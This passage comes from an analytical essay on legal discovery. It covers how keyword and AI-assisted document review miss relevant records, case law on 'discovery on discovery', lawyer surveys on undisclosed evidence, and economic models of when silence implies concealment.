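A very long list of search terms can have the same weakness. J.P. Morgan used about 80,000 terms in the *Fort Worth* case and got some 875,000 hits, but nearly all the terms were names, dates and numbers of loans and securities, or variations on them. The investors argued that people writing informal emails wouldn't quote a loan number, and that some documents were older than the numbers. They proposed terms such as "awful" and "toxic" near words like "delinquent". After testing a small sample of these terms, the bank estimated that they would bring in more than 11 million additional documents.

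Francis thought both sides had a point. He told them to negotiate and said he would otherwise appoint a special master to recommend a method.

### Blair and Maron

Nobody in that dispute had measured how many relevant documents either list would miss. Decades earlier, Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, had shown how wrong searchers can be about how much they miss. They tested IBM's STAIRS search program on just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, that a company had gathered to defend a lawsuit. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) later revealed that the suit was over the construction of the Bay Area's BART rail system and involved $237 million.

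Two of the defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned these into searches. The lawyers read the results and asked for changes until they believed they had at least 75 percent of the relevant documents on each subject, the minimum they had said at the start that they needed.

Blair and Maron then drew random samples from parts of the database that the searches hadn't retrieved but that seemed likely to hold relevant documents. They mixed these with ordinary results so that the lawyers didn't know which they were judging. Recall, the share of all relevant documents that a search finds, averaged 20 percent across the 40 requests they measured and ranged from 2.8 to 78.7 percent. These figures were upper limits, because the parts they didn't sample could also have held relevant documents.

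The searches failed because people used different words for the same thing. The lawyers searched for "accident", but employees who might have been to blame wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". One set of minutes began with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. A device that the lawyers knew as "trap correction" appeared under four other names, including "wire warp" and "Roman circle method". The researchers spent a week following those names and stopped only because they ran out of time.

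Requiring more than one keyword made searches miss more relevant documents. Suppose a searcher has a 60 percent chance of thinking of one useful word, and a relevant document has a 70 percent chance of containing it. For a second word, the chances are 50 and 60 percent. If the search requires both words and the chances are independent, it finds a given relevant document with probability 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 13 percent.

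The lawyers had little reason to notice that their searches were missing documents, because about 79 percent of the documents they received were relevant. They were searching their own side's collection in a case they knew well, so being the responding party doesn't solve the vocabulary problem.

Salton (1986), a leading researcher on text searching, considered the 20 percent figure typical of the systems then in use. According to Blair, IBM had claimed 80 to 90 percent from internal studies. The experiment covered one lawsuit, two lawyers and old software, so it can't establish the recall of a search today. It is still good evidence that a searcher's confidence is no substitute for sampling the documents the search did not return.

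### Machine-assisted review

In technology-assisted review, the older kind of machine-assisted review, people mark a sample of documents as relevant or not. Software learns from the sample and ranks the rest by likely relevance, so it can find a document about a fire that doesn't contain the word "fire". Reviewers may read only the higher-ranked documents.

In generative AI review, a large language model applies written instructions to each document and outputs a decision with reasons. It may not need a sample of marked documents. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case in California, LinkedIn used such a product to make the final relevance decisions, and people checked samples.

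LinkedIn ran 25 search strings over the files of nineteen custodians, then gave an AI tool only the documents that matched. The plaintiffs wanted the tool to read every file. They also asked for its error rate, the number of people checking it, and an estimate of the relevant documents it had rejected. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) reports that the magistrate judge refused all of these requests in an order of June 30, 2026. The plaintiffs hadn't shown that any search string was too narrow, and reading every file would have meant running several terabytes through the tool.

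The judge also treated generative AI as a form of technology-assisted review. The parties' existing agreement required them to disclose only that they were using such review, and LinkedIn had done so.

The law firm Sidley (2024) describes a decision stating that courts generally leave a responding party's use of older tools alone unless its opponent shows a specific deficiency or an unreasonable process. In 2025 a federal court in Illinois refused to make a plaintiff disclose its search protocol, according to Sidley's *Notable Cases and Events in eDiscovery* (2025). But judges do step in when the process fails. In January 2026 Austin reported sanctions over a flawed machine-assisted review.

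Parties can agree to more, as they did in *James v. Cerebras Systems*, a case from the same California district. They agreed to exchange the AI's instructions, the calculations behind their quality checks, and estimates of what the AI had missed. A side that wanted to run keywords before the AI had to compare the results with and without them, and let the other side sample the excluded documents. I think the two cases are compatible, since nobody in *Cerebras* asked a judge to impose those terms on an unwilling party, though ACEDS sees them as opposite instincts within one court. Whether the rules ever require such terms is still open. For now, a requesting party should ask for them when negotiating the search agreement, before it knows whether it will need them.

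### Working out what a search missed

The estimate that the LinkedIn plaintiffs wanted comes from an elusion test, in which a person reads a random sample of the documents the search rejected and counts the relevant ones.

Suppose the toaster company's search finds 30,400 relevant documents and rejects 900,000. Reviewers read 1,500 of the rejected ones and find that 6 are relevant. The calculation is:

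- Share of rejected documents that are relevant: 6 / 1,500 = 0.4 percent
- Estimated relevant documents missed: 0.4 percent × 900,000 = 3,600
- Estimated recall: 30,400 / (30,400 + 3,600) = about 89 percent

The 0.4 percent means little by itself. If the search had found only 2,000 relevant documents, the same sample would imply recall of 2,000 / 5,600, or about 36 percent. A company that reports only the low rate of missed documents leaves out how many relevant documents the search found, which its opponent needs to interpret that rate.

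The recall estimate also relies on only six relevant documents from the sample. Each one represents 600 in the rejected pile, so if a stricter reviewer had marked eight relevant instead of six, estimated recall would fall to 86 percent. Even if the reviewers judge every document correctly, chance affects how many relevant documents are in the sample. A standard 95 percent confidence interval (the exact binomial one) for the number of missed documents runs from about 1,300 to 7,800, which puts recall between roughly 80 and 96 percent. A larger sample would narrow the range.

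If the company ran keywords before the AI, and the 900,000 documents are only those the AI rejected, the estimate also leaves out everything the keywords removed. Suppose the keywords kept 60 percent of the relevant documents and the AI found 89 percent of those. Recall across the whole collection would be about 53 percent, but the estimate would be 89 percent.

The pile also contains nothing from people whose files the company never collected. Suppose Ruiz and the project assistant weren't on the custodian list, and their folders hold another 16,000 relevant documents. The company has then found 30,400 of the 50,000 relevant documents, or about 61 percent. The elusion test would still give 89 percent, no matter how many documents the reviewers sampled. At UBS, such a test would have missed the emails that nobody had asked Kim to hand over.

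## How can a party show that something is missing?

Suppose the consumer has now asked for the right records in the company's own words, and the company has sent her fourteen failure reports about the Magpie toaster. She can't tell from what she receives whether the company had only those fourteen or as many as forty. This is a second form of the knowledge problem, in which a party can describe what it wants but can't tell whether it got all of it. An elusion test wouldn't settle the matter, even if she had a right to see the result.

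The requesting party would like to ask who searched, where they looked and which search terms they used. This is discovery on discovery, which some judges call "meta-discovery". Courts commonly refuse it unless the party has an "adequate factual basis" for doubting the search, and general distrust of the other side isn't enough.

### The circle

Put strictly, the difficulty runs like this:

1. A court lets a party examine its opponent's search only if the party shows that the opponent probably left something out.
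2. Only the missing documents, or the opponent's records of the search, can show that.
3. Only the opponent has those.
4. The party can get them only by examining the search.

If all four statements are true, a party can examine a search only when it already has what the examination would produce.

In *Graff v. Haverhill North Coke* (2011), one of many cases that Shaffer collects, the plaintiffs asked a federal court in Ohio to make the defendants run the plaintiffs' search terms over all the defendants' electronic records and reveal how they had searched. The court acknowledged "the obvious response" that nobody can identify a document they don't know about, but it refused the request because the plaintiffs had the burden of persuasion and couldn't name anything missing from the tens of thousands of pages they had received.

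Yet parties do win these disputes, so at least one of the four statements must be false.

### How much must a party prove?

Courts vary in how much doubt they require. The strictest standard comes from the Sedona Conference, whose comment on Principle 6 would bar discovery on discovery without "specific, tangible, evidence-based indicia" of a material failure. Shaffer reviewed the cases and found that they don't support such a "draconian" standard. Even reluctant judges have accepted "some showing", a "colorable showing" or a "reasonable deduction" that other documents exist. The wording matters because a party can hardly prove a material failure without knowing roughly what its opponent failed to produce, but it can deduce from documents it already has that others exist.

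Some judges have asked for even less. In *Cotton v. Costco* (2013), a plaintiff in Kansas wanted testimony about Costco's computer systems and its efforts to find and produce electronic records. Costco objected that nobody had shown any sign of lost evidence. The judge remarked that it is "somewhat difficult" to evaluate an opponent's search without knowing what steps the opponent took. He allowed the questions because Costco had offered no estimate of what answering them would cost.

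Part of the explanation is that the party asking for an order had to justify it. The *Graff* plaintiffs had to justify compelling an answer, whereas Costco had to justify blocking a deposition. A requesting party may therefore do better to serve a deposition notice and leave its opponent to object.

Other rulings are stricter. In a column, the law firm Paul, Weiss (2023) described a decision by Magistrate Judge Sunil Harjani, who found that the federal rules don't specify what a party must prove to get discovery on discovery. He saw a consensus that judges should scrutinise such requests closely and decide them case by case. He also held that a judge may order discovery on discovery as a sanction when a lawyer has signed a response without making a reasonable inquiry. This is of little use to a party that only suspects something is missing, because it would first have to establish the violation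 it wants to investigate.

Asking early doesn't always help either. The plaintiffs in *Miller v. York Risk Services* (2014) wanted to begin with a deposition on how the defendant stored its electronic records, so that they could write better requests. An Arizona federal court said this put "the cart before the horse" and told them to start with the substance of the case. If a judge also demands proof of a defect once the documents have arrived, a party can be refused this information at the start and then need it to prove that something is missing.

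### Documents that mention other documents

A party can use the documents it has received to show that others are missing, because office documents often refer to one another. An email answers an earlier email, a report has numbered attachments, and minutes record that somebody promised to circulate a spreadsheet. A party that has a reply but not the message it answers has evidence of a gap and can identify what is missing.

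In *Eagle View v. GAF*, a patent case in Utah, such references helped GAF, the defendant, get a new search. GAF had asked for documents about sales and licences of a program called EFS. EagleView produced nothing and said it had searched with reasonable diligence, although public documents mentioned licence agreements. In July 2023 the magistrate judge, Daphne Oberg, ordered a new search on terms the parties were to discuss. She refused to make EagleView describe its earlier search, and said that if the new one found nothing, GAF would have to accept the answer unless it had facts suggesting otherwise.

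The new search turned up 227 documents, with evidence of 71 licences from before the 2009 date that mattered for the patents. GAF read them closely and found three kinds of loose end:

- some licences were incomplete, and a few consisted only of a signature page
- others appeared only in later papers, such as renewals, without the original licence
- the documents named places where more records were likely to be, including a customer database called Soffront and the company's intranet

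GAF also pointed to people who, according to the documents, had worked on EFS but whose own files had yielded nothing. EagleView offered a witness to testify about which repositories had existed over the years, but not about whether anyone had searched them. In February 2024 Oberg found that offer insufficient and ordered testimony on the repositories, the searches, and what had happened to any missing records.

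GAF needed two motions and a bit of luck. If no public document had mentioned the licences, Oberg might not have ordered the second search, and GAF would have had no documents to check for references.

The consumer can use the same method at little expense by listing every file, attachment, meeting and system that the documents mention, with the page where each appears, and marking the ones she hasn't received. If failure report 9 refers to photographs and the company sent none, she can ask for them. If she still doesn't receive them, she has a specific defect to show a judge. But references lead only to records connected with something she already has. The company's first 600 pages never mentioned Dunmore Testing or QTrack, so reading them closely would not have revealed either one.

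### Gaps in time

Dates can reveal a gap even when no document mentions a missing one. In *Adamson v. Pierce County* (2023), sheriff's deputies in Washington State sued their county for allegedly violating their civil rights. After losing two motions for more discovery, they listed deposition topics on how the county had searched for records and answered their requests, and on text messages they believed it had destroyed from 2019 onwards.

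According to the law firm Sidley, magistrate judge Grady Leupold rejected the general topics as "impermissibly broad meta-discovery". But the county's text messages appeared to have a gap that began in 2019. The county replied that the deputies' lawyer already knew about the subject, which didn't explain the gap. Leupold allowed questions about how the county had kept text messages after 2019, whether employees could delete them from work phones, what restrictions applied, and whether any surviving data recorded the deletions.

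Leupold said that the county, which had filed the motion, bore a heavy burden, but he still required the deputies to show a specific deficiency. So leaving the opponent to object, which seems to have worked against Costco, is not always enough. Being able to name a type of record and a starting date helped the deputies most.

A gap may have an innocent cause, such as a department changing phones or a project pausing for a year. That is a reason to allow the question, since the county could give a simple explanation in a few minutes of testimony.

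### When almost nothing arrives

An opponent that claims to have no records can be easier to challenge than one that sends thousands of pages. eDiscovery Today's *Defendants Ordered to Designate 30(b)(6) Deposition Witnesses* describes the case of Puckett, who spent 19 years in prison for a robbery and murder he didn't commit. After a court found him innocent, he sued Sacramento County and others for withholding or ignoring evidence that would have cleared him. When he requested documents, the defendants repeatedly answered that the records had never existed or that nobody had kept them.

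Puckett asked for organisational testimony on three topics: the policies for keeping or destroying the records, the searches the defendants had made, and anything else they had done to answer his requests. The defendants objected that this was premature discovery on discovery and that there was no evidence of bad faith. In February 2024 the magistrate judge, Deborah Barnes, ordered them to name witnesses within 14 days. She wrote that their production was "less than incomplete, it has been essentially nonexistent". She also rejected their complaint about burden because, as Sidley notes, they gave no details of the time or money involved.

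Barnes thus allowed a question about searches much like the one Leupold had refused three months earlier. But the records were different, and Leupold had already turned down two requests for more discovery. Puckett had nothing to examine for gaps, so if Barnes had required him to identify a particular missing document, the defendants would have gained by producing none.

Her order also makes sense if the defendants were telling the truth. Police and prosecutors may well have discarded papers from such an old case. Puckett would then learn from testimony about retention policies when the records were discarded and whether the rules of the time allowed it.

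### Copies in other hands

Outsiders sometimes have copies of an opponent's documents. Letters and emails go to suppliers, accountants and regulators, and a party can subpoena documents from these outsiders. If an outsider produces a message that the opponent should also have had but did not produce, the party has direct proof that something is missing.

In *Freedman v. Weatherford*, investors accused an oil services company of issuing false earnings statements for 2007 to 2010. They asked for reports comparing Weatherford's search for their case with two searches from earlier internal investigations, and with the results of their own proposed search terms. Weatherford said that even a sample report had taken several weeks, over 250 hours of a vendor's time and 750 hours of computer processing, according to K&L Gates' *Freedman v. Weatherford Int'l, Ltd* (2014). Judge Francis, who had earlier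 decided the dispute over J.P. Morgan's custodians, refused the request because the investors had given no adequate factual basis for thinking that documents were missing.

The requesting party in *Freedman v. Weatherford International Ltd. et al* came back with 18 emails from important Weatherford employees. KPMG, an accounting firm that had worked with Weatherford, had produced the emails, but Weatherford had not. Francis (2014) agreed to reconsider the request for reports on the earlier investigations, then refused it again. At most three of the emails contained the words used in those investigations, so the reports would have done little to find documents like them. He also thought it unsurprising that a company that had produced nearly 4.4 million pages had let some documents fall "through the cracks".

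Francis had a sound reason to refuse the investors' request, because it did not match the gap they had shown. Emails were missing from certain people's files. Weatherford might have failed to collect those mailboxes, the employees might have deleted the messages, or the search terms might have missed them. Francis observed that the investors were not asking about Weatherford's search efforts at all. A short set of questions about the 18 emails would have fitted the evidence much better, though he might still have refused to allow them.

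His comparison with the 4.4 million pages is less convincing, because a large production can still miss many relevant documents. A better comparison would use only the relevant Weatherford emails that KPMG held. If there were 20 and Weatherford had failed to produce 18 of them, its recall on that group was 10 percent, but if there were 2,000, it was about 99 percent. The order doesn't give the total, and the investors would have strengthened their case by counting it. Even a full count would cover only messages that left the company, and people may write more frankly to colleagues than to their accountants.

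Other courts have reacted to small numbers of missing documents much as Francis did. Shaffer cites one that refused further inquiry when three emails were missing and another that refused a forensic examination of computers when two were missing. A party with only a few examples should therefore explain what connects them, such as one author or one month, because a pattern, unlike scattered omissions, suggests a fault in the search.

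### Testimony that contradicts the production

Witnesses can also supply the factual basis, as Ford's employees did in *Burd* when they described how they had chosen their own documents. In *Desire v. Rainbow USA* (2016), which Shaffer also describes, a company's designee admitted that nobody had ever searched some of its paper and electronic records. The company said it had since searched again, but the plaintiff did not know how. The court ordered the company to hand over what it had found and to explain the search in a declaration under penalty of perjury.

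Questions about everyday habits can reveal that records are disappearing. In *Jones Eagle v. Ward*, decided in Arkansas in January 2026, the court learned that a lawyer, Alexandra Benton, had set her phone to delete material automatically after one year. EDRM's *The Court is keenly interested* (2026) reports that this made the judge doubt whether the defendants' lawyers had ever issued a litigation hold, which is an instruction to keep everything relevant to a case. The court said that an adequate hold must warn people to switch off automatic deletion. The phone setting was enough to raise the issue without anyone producing a deleted message.

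The opponent is often not the only source of evidence, because witnesses, outsiders and public files can provide some of it. Showing that a record is missing is impossible only when nobody mentions the record, its absence leaves no gap, and it never left the organisation.

### A written account instead of a deposition

Judges can also order the responding party to describe its search before anyone has proved a defect. In *New Orleans Regional Physician Hospital Organization v. United States* (2015), the Court of Federal Claims told the government to submit sworn statements from the people who had searched for documents. Twenty-four of them did, and their statements showed that lawyers had supervised the search very little and that nobody had required the searchers to record their search terms. Based on that evidence, the court ordered the government to say who had searched, where, with which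 terms, and how many documents they had found. The plaintiff therefore got the factual basis for its challenge from the government before it had to argue that the search was inadequate.

In *American Home Assurance v. Greater Omaha Packing* (2013), a Nebraska court declined to order more documents because the insurer couldn't show that the meat packer had withheld anything in particular. But it made the packer list the sources it had searched or planned to search, and the search terms for each, so that the insurer would have a fair chance to challenge the result.

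Written accounts can also replace a failed deposition. In *Newman v. Borders* (2009), a race discrimination case in Washington, the company's designated witness knew too little about its rules for keeping email or how it had searched. K&L Gates' *Newman v. Borders* reports that the court refused the plaintiff more depositions and instead wrote nine questions for the company to answer by affidavit. This was cheaper than another day of testimony, and the judge could word the questions to prevent evasion, but the plaintiff lost the chance to follow up on the answers.

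Lawyers usually draft such statements, which can make the statements less candid. In a 2011 California case that Shaffer cites, the court found the declarations it had ordered "often evasive and unforthcoming".

### What the restrictive rule protects, and whom it rewards

Judges who resist discovery on discovery worry that disputes over document searches will overtake the lawsuit itself. In an antitrust case over airline baggage fees, a Georgia federal court said in 2015 that such disputes had derailed the case for more than a year. In *Hubbard v. Potter* (2008), a federal court in Washington reasoned that discovery "would never end" if the mere possibility of further documents were enough. It added that a party may have received nothing more because nothing more existed. In *Ford Motor v. Edgewood Properties* (2009), a New Jersey court objected to making a company go to "herculean and costly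 lengths" to answer a bare accusation.

The restrictive view also relies on trust in lawyers, who have a professional duty to be honest with the court as well as duties under Rule 26(g). Without that trust, every production would need an audit, and the audits might need checking too.

Trusting the other side failed in a case involving the drug company Fisons. In March 1990, an anonymous whistle-blower leaked a company document that Fisons and its Seattle law firm, Bogle & Gates, had kept from their opponents. According to Taylor's *Sleazy In Seattle*, the firm and the company later agreed to pay $325,000 in sanctions. Discovery hadn't brought out the document, so there would have been no sanctions without the leak.

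The signs described above come mostly from carelessness. A company that produces a signature page without the contract, or a renewal without the original, reveals that something is missing. One that removes a whole project from its files leaves much less evidence, as does an honest company that never thought to look in Ruiz's laptop folder. A rule that requires such signs is therefore good at catching careless searches but likely to miss careful concealment and honest oversights that leave no trace. In *Whitesell v. Electrolux* (2015), a Georgia court promised to use "exacting force" to punish any concealment it detected, but refused questions that, as Shaffer points out, might have helped detect it.

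Looser rules wouldn't catch every liar either, since a dishonest witness can also lie about the search. But they would help the requesting party find honest oversights, which are probably more common. If the company has to list its custodians, the consumer can see that Ruiz isn't among them.

Requiring the responding party to give a short sworn list of sources, people, dates and search terms in every sizeable case would meet most of the concern about endless side disputes. That party already has this information, or should. Shaffer doesn't propose a general duty, and he thinks tests of an opponent's search should mostly come after a problem appears. He does suggest that disclosing some information early may be a party's best defence against later motions. The stronger objection is that parties would argue over the list itself, which is presumably why the Nebraska insurer wanted it.

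Courts were still divided in the summer of 2026. In the LinkedIn case, the judge refused to order figures on the AI review tool, finding that the number of documents didn't justify the request by itself, according to eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026). About ten days later, John Bates, a federal judge in Washington, sided with plaintiffs who say that companies administering class action settlements took kickbacks from banks. eDiscovery Today's *Court Agrees with Plaintiffs on Most Disputed Items* (2026) lists search methods, openness about machine-assisted review, and the checking of results among the points they won. A New York Law Journal (2025) column describes a limit on the period that discovery covers. The plaintiff in that case alleged continuing harm, and the court accepted some extension but would not allow "perpetual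 discovery".

### What lawyers say stayed hidden

Court rulings concern only the gaps that somebody noticed. To find out how often evidence goes undiscovered, a researcher has to ask the people who held it. Wayne Brazil did so around 1980, in interviews with 180 litigators in the Chicago area. Brazil (1980), in *Views from the Front Lines*, called the work a pilot effort. McKenna and Wiggins (1998), in *Empirical Research on Civil Discovery*, summarise the results for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts:

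| What lawyers said had happened to them at least once | Share | Their estimate of how often |
|---|---|---|
| Settled while holding arguably significant information that the other side hadn't found | 96% | 1 in 2 settlements for large-case lawyers, 1 in 4 for small-case lawyers |
| Took a case through trial in the same position | 79% | |
| Settled while suspecting that the other side had kept back something arguably important | 88% | |
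| Met undiscovered information as a surprise at trial | 83% | 10% of trials |
| Prepared a witness in a way that led the other side to miss significant information at a deposition | 95% | 50% of cases |
| Made an early settlement offer to stop damaging information from coming out | 81% | rarely |

Large-case lawyers were those whose median case was worth at least $1 million, and small-case lawyers those whose median was $25,000 or less. Only 56 percent of the interviewees fell into either group. The lawyers reported that large cases brought out less of the evidence than small ones despite their bigger budgets, perhaps because there is more to find and the holders have more reason to resist. Still, 81 percent remembered giving up on some information because of the cost of pursuing it.

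An earlier survey of discovery in federal cases, which the rules committee requested from Columbia Law School in the 1960s, was more favorable. According to the committee's statement on the 1970 amendments, published by GovInfo, the survey found no "widespread or profound failings" in the scope or availability of discovery, and found that discovery often supplied evidence the parties would not otherwise have had. McKenna and Wiggins report that 78 percent of the lawyers said discovery had helped a just outcome, while 21 percent said it made no difference. Only 15 percent thought their opponents had used it to harass them even slightly. The most common complaints were about evasive or late answers to interrogatories.

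The two surveys are compatible because they asked different things. Discovery can help in most cases and still miss something important in many of them. In the Columbia survey, lawyers who had used discovery were more likely to say that all the relevant evidence came out at trial, but only 13 trials in the sample involved no discovery, which is too few for a firm comparison.

The Federal Judicial Center's early work mostly counted discovery requests and sorted complaints. A 1978 study of more than 3,000 federal cases in six cities found that 52 percent had no formal discovery on file. Segal (1978), in *Survey of Literature on Discovery From 1970 to the Present*, identified too much discovery and evasive or incomplete responses as the two main complaints in the legal press. Burke and Ebersole (1980), in *Discovery Problems in Civil Cases*, interviewed lawyers from cases with suspected problems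 and found that resistance to discovery was more likely than excessive discovery to bring in a judge.

Local courts in Los Angeles ran perhaps the closest thing to an experiment, a programme that abolished interrogatories and severely limited depositions. Cases moved faster, but lawyers felt that settlements and trials suffered because they couldn't discover relevant evidence.

Brazil's 96 percent figure means only that nearly every lawyer could remember at least one such settlement in a whole career. The frequency estimates are more informative, but they rely on memory and on what each lawyer considered "arguably significant". Some lawyers may have exaggerated their skill at keeping secrets, and others may have played down conduct that sounded improper. The lawyers worked in one city, before email and the duty of initial disclosure.

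The answers don't separate the different causes. A lawyer may have held something back because nobody asked for it, the request was too vague, it was privileged, or the client broke the rules. Only the first two are clearly cases of the knowledge problem. The figures also don't show whether the information would have changed the result, and McKenna and Wiggins found no study that had measured whether outcomes were just.

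McKenna and Wiggins recommend asking lawyers about particular cases, because lawyers asked about discovery in general may repeat what the profession believes. Willging, Shapard and colleagues (1997) did this in *Discovery and Disclosure Practice, Problems, and Proposals for Change*, a national survey of lawyers from closed federal cases. McKenna and Wiggins also suggest that lawyers keep diaries of each discovery step and the reason for it, though they expect confidentiality to make that difficult.

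Even a candid lawyer can report only what they knew, so a survey of lawyers misses any record that the holder's own lawyers never found.

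## What can be inferred when nothing is volunteered?

A party that asks for a record and gets nothing must decide what to infer from the other side's silence. Economic theory on this question concerns people who can choose whether to show their evidence, such as a seller who knows a product's faults. Discovery can compel an answer, but a responding party has no duty to mention a document that falls outside every request, and the lawyers Brazil interviewed often settled cases with significant undisclosed information still in their files.

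### Why silence should suggest the worst

Economists call the central argument unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained it with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing or something vague like "at least three", but can't lie. A buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three" and got a better price. Likewise, the buyer should take "at least six" to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven, so the seller gains nothing by being vague.

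Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, go through the process in stages. Suppose students' grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students with at least 3.8 reveal theirs. The silent students then average 2.9, so anyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better to reveal theirs too. Once they do, the average of the remaining silent students falls to 2.45, and those above 2.45 have a reason to reveal theirs. This continues until only a student with exactly 2.0 has nothing to gain by revealing it.

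Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one but not falsify it. Because the salesman can always reveal everything, he will never settle for a lower estimate of his product than full disclosure would bring. If concealment raised the estimate for some products and lowered it for none, the buyer would overestimate the products on average. A buyer who understands the salesman's motives doesn't make that mistake, so the salesman can't gain by concealing data. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

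By this reasoning, if the toaster company never mentions heat tests, the consumer should assume that the toaster got the worst possible result.

### What the argument takes for granted

She would be unwise to assume that without checking several conditions:

- The company has the evidence, and she knows that it does. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples.
- The company can stay silent or be vague, but it can't lie or forge evidence.
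- Showing the evidence and checking it cost almost nothing.
- She knows what the company wants her to believe, just as buyers know that a seller wants them to expect more apples.
- She works through the whole argument, and the company expects her to.
- She knows what kind of fact is missing.

Milgrom admitted that his version takes checking to an extreme, because the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." A requesting party would like to do the same, and discovery on discovery is largely an attempt to get closer to that.

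If disclosure has a cost, a party may withhold evidence that is not the worst possible, even when everyone knows that the evidence exists. Smith explains a model of this that Verrecchia published in 1983. Suppose evidence is scored from 0, the worst possible for its holder, to 1, the best, with every score equally likely, and disclosure costs the holder *c* on the same scale. If everyone with a score below some threshold *T* stays silent, the silent holders average *T*/2. A holder exactly at the threshold does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so *T* − *c* = *T*/2, which gives *T* = 2*c*. With a cost of 0.1, everyone below 0.2 stays silent. The toaster company might withhold a design file only because competitors could copy it, and the consumer would be wrong to infer that the design is as bad as possible.

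### When the holder may have nothing

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers would withhold information, such as a forecast, whose release would move a company's share price but not its earnings. One of his explanations was that investors can't be sure the manager has a forecast. A manager who has none can't prove it, so a manager with a bad forecast can keep quiet and pass for one with no forecast. The court in *Hubbard v. Potter* was similarly unsure whether there was anything more to find.

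The toaster case shows how much a company is protected by outsiders' doubt about whether it has a test result. Suppose there is a probability *q* that the company has tested its toaster for fire risk. The test gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is the safest and every score is equally likely. The company can't forge a result, and it wants outsiders to rate the toaster's safety as highly as possible.

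1. A company that shows its result gets an estimate equal to its score. A silent company gets whatever estimate outsiders attach to silence. So a company conceals its result if the score is below that estimate and shows it otherwise. Call the dividing line *t*. It is both the lowest score that a company will show and the estimate that outsiders attach to silence.
2. Two groups of companies are silent. A share 1 − *q* of all companies have no result, and a share *qt* have a result below *t* and conceal it.
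3. The toasters of companies with no result are average, so their expected score is 1/2. The concealed results lie evenly between 0 and *t*, so they average *t*/2.
4. Outsiders can't tell the groups apart, so they take the average of both, weighted by size: *t* = [(1 − *q*) × 1/2 + *qt* × *t*/2] / [(1 − *q*) + *qt*].
5. Multiplying out gives *qt*² + 2(1 − *q*)*t* − (1 − *q*) = 0.
6. The positive solution is *t* = (√(1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)) / *q*.

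If *q* is 0.75, then √(1 − *q*) is 0.5, and *t* is (0.5 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 1/3. Out of 100 companies, 75 have a test result, and a third of those, or 25, conceal it. The other 25 companies have no result, so 50 are silent, and half of those are hiding a result. Outsiders rate each silent company's toaster at 1/3. That is too low for the companies that never ran a test, whose toasters average 1/2, and too high for those concealing a bad result, whose toasters average 1/6.

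The same formula gives the results for other values of *q*:

| Chance that a company has a result (*q*) | Companies with a result that conceal it | All companies that are silent | Silent companies that are concealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 46% | 87% | 13% |
| 50% | 41% | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 24% | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 9% | 10% | 90% |

As *q* approaches 100 percent, concealment disappears and Grossman's result returns, but the change is slow. Even if outsiders are 99 percent sure that a company has a result, a company whose score is in the worst 9 percent still does better by staying silent. A little doubt is therefore enough to protect the most damaging evidence, which is what a requesting party most wants.

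The percentages depend on every score being equally likely. But Smith proves more generally that there is a single dividing line, that it is below the average score, and that it rises as outsiders become less sure the holder has anything.

The same doubt arises when a witness claims not to know. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* uses the example of Alberto Gonzales, a former US attorney general whose motives the paper calls still murky years later. Listeners are unsure of the facts and of how much the witness knows about them, so unravelling stops working. The consumer's lawyer is in the same position when Ruiz says he doesn't remember an email about a fire.

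### What an existence question adds

An existence question can remove the doubt. Suppose a court makes all 100 companies state under oath whether they have a fire test result, and they all tell the truth. The 25 with no result say so, and outsiders raise their estimate of those toasters from 1/3 to 1/2. The other 75 say they have one, so *q* is now 1 for them. Silence about the score no longer protects the 25 that were concealing a result, so they might as well show it. Outsiders have learned something about half the companies before the court has ordered anyone to produce a document.

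Existence questions benefit companies with nothing to hide, because outsiders no longer suspect them once they answer. This counters the complaint that such questions only burden the responding party, although the company still has to pay to find the answers.

In a lawsuit, the requesting party can do more than infer. Once the toaster company admits that it has a test result, the consumer can demand it in a request for production, and the company can't answer that nothing more exists. The inference matters most when she can't get the document soon, for instance because the company objects or the parties are negotiating a settlement.

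Another of Dye's models, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, comes closer to this situation. Each investor finds out, with some probability, whether a firm has received information. The more likely investors are to find out, the less the firm withholds. This is the finding that bears on discovery, and it agrees with the calculation above. Investors also bid for the firm in a sealed auction. A higher chance of being informed lowers the expected price when that chance is small but raises it when the chance is large. Dye attributes this to the winner's curse, the tendency of the winning bidder to have overestimated what is for sale.

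The benefit depends on a truthful answer. Dye's 1985 explanation assumes that a manager can't credibly say "I have nothing", and an oath makes that statement somewhat more credible. Grossman made a related point about sellers whose claims buyers can't check. Such a seller can offer a guarantee against breakdown, which costs more to honour if the product is bad, so buyers can treat anything less than a full guarantee as a warning. A sworn denial is a little like a guarantee, since the company risks a penalty if the document turns up. But it is weaker, because a breakdown is obvious to the owner and a hidden document may never surface.

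Tougher sanctions may not always bring out more documents. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, modeled sellers who must compensate buyers if an investigator later finds that they withheld information. Over a wide range of conditions, sellers disclosed less as the compensation increased. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more for something the seller says nothing about, which makes silence more attractive. The compensation is also proportional to the overpayment, so it reduces the seller's gain from silence without eliminating it. A fine set by a judge would work this way only if the other side could count on receiving it and settled on different terms as a result.

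A truthful company can also give a wrong answer. The holder in these models knows what it has, while a large organisation often doesn't. UBS's lawyers, for example, could have denied in good faith that Tong's file on Zubulake existed.

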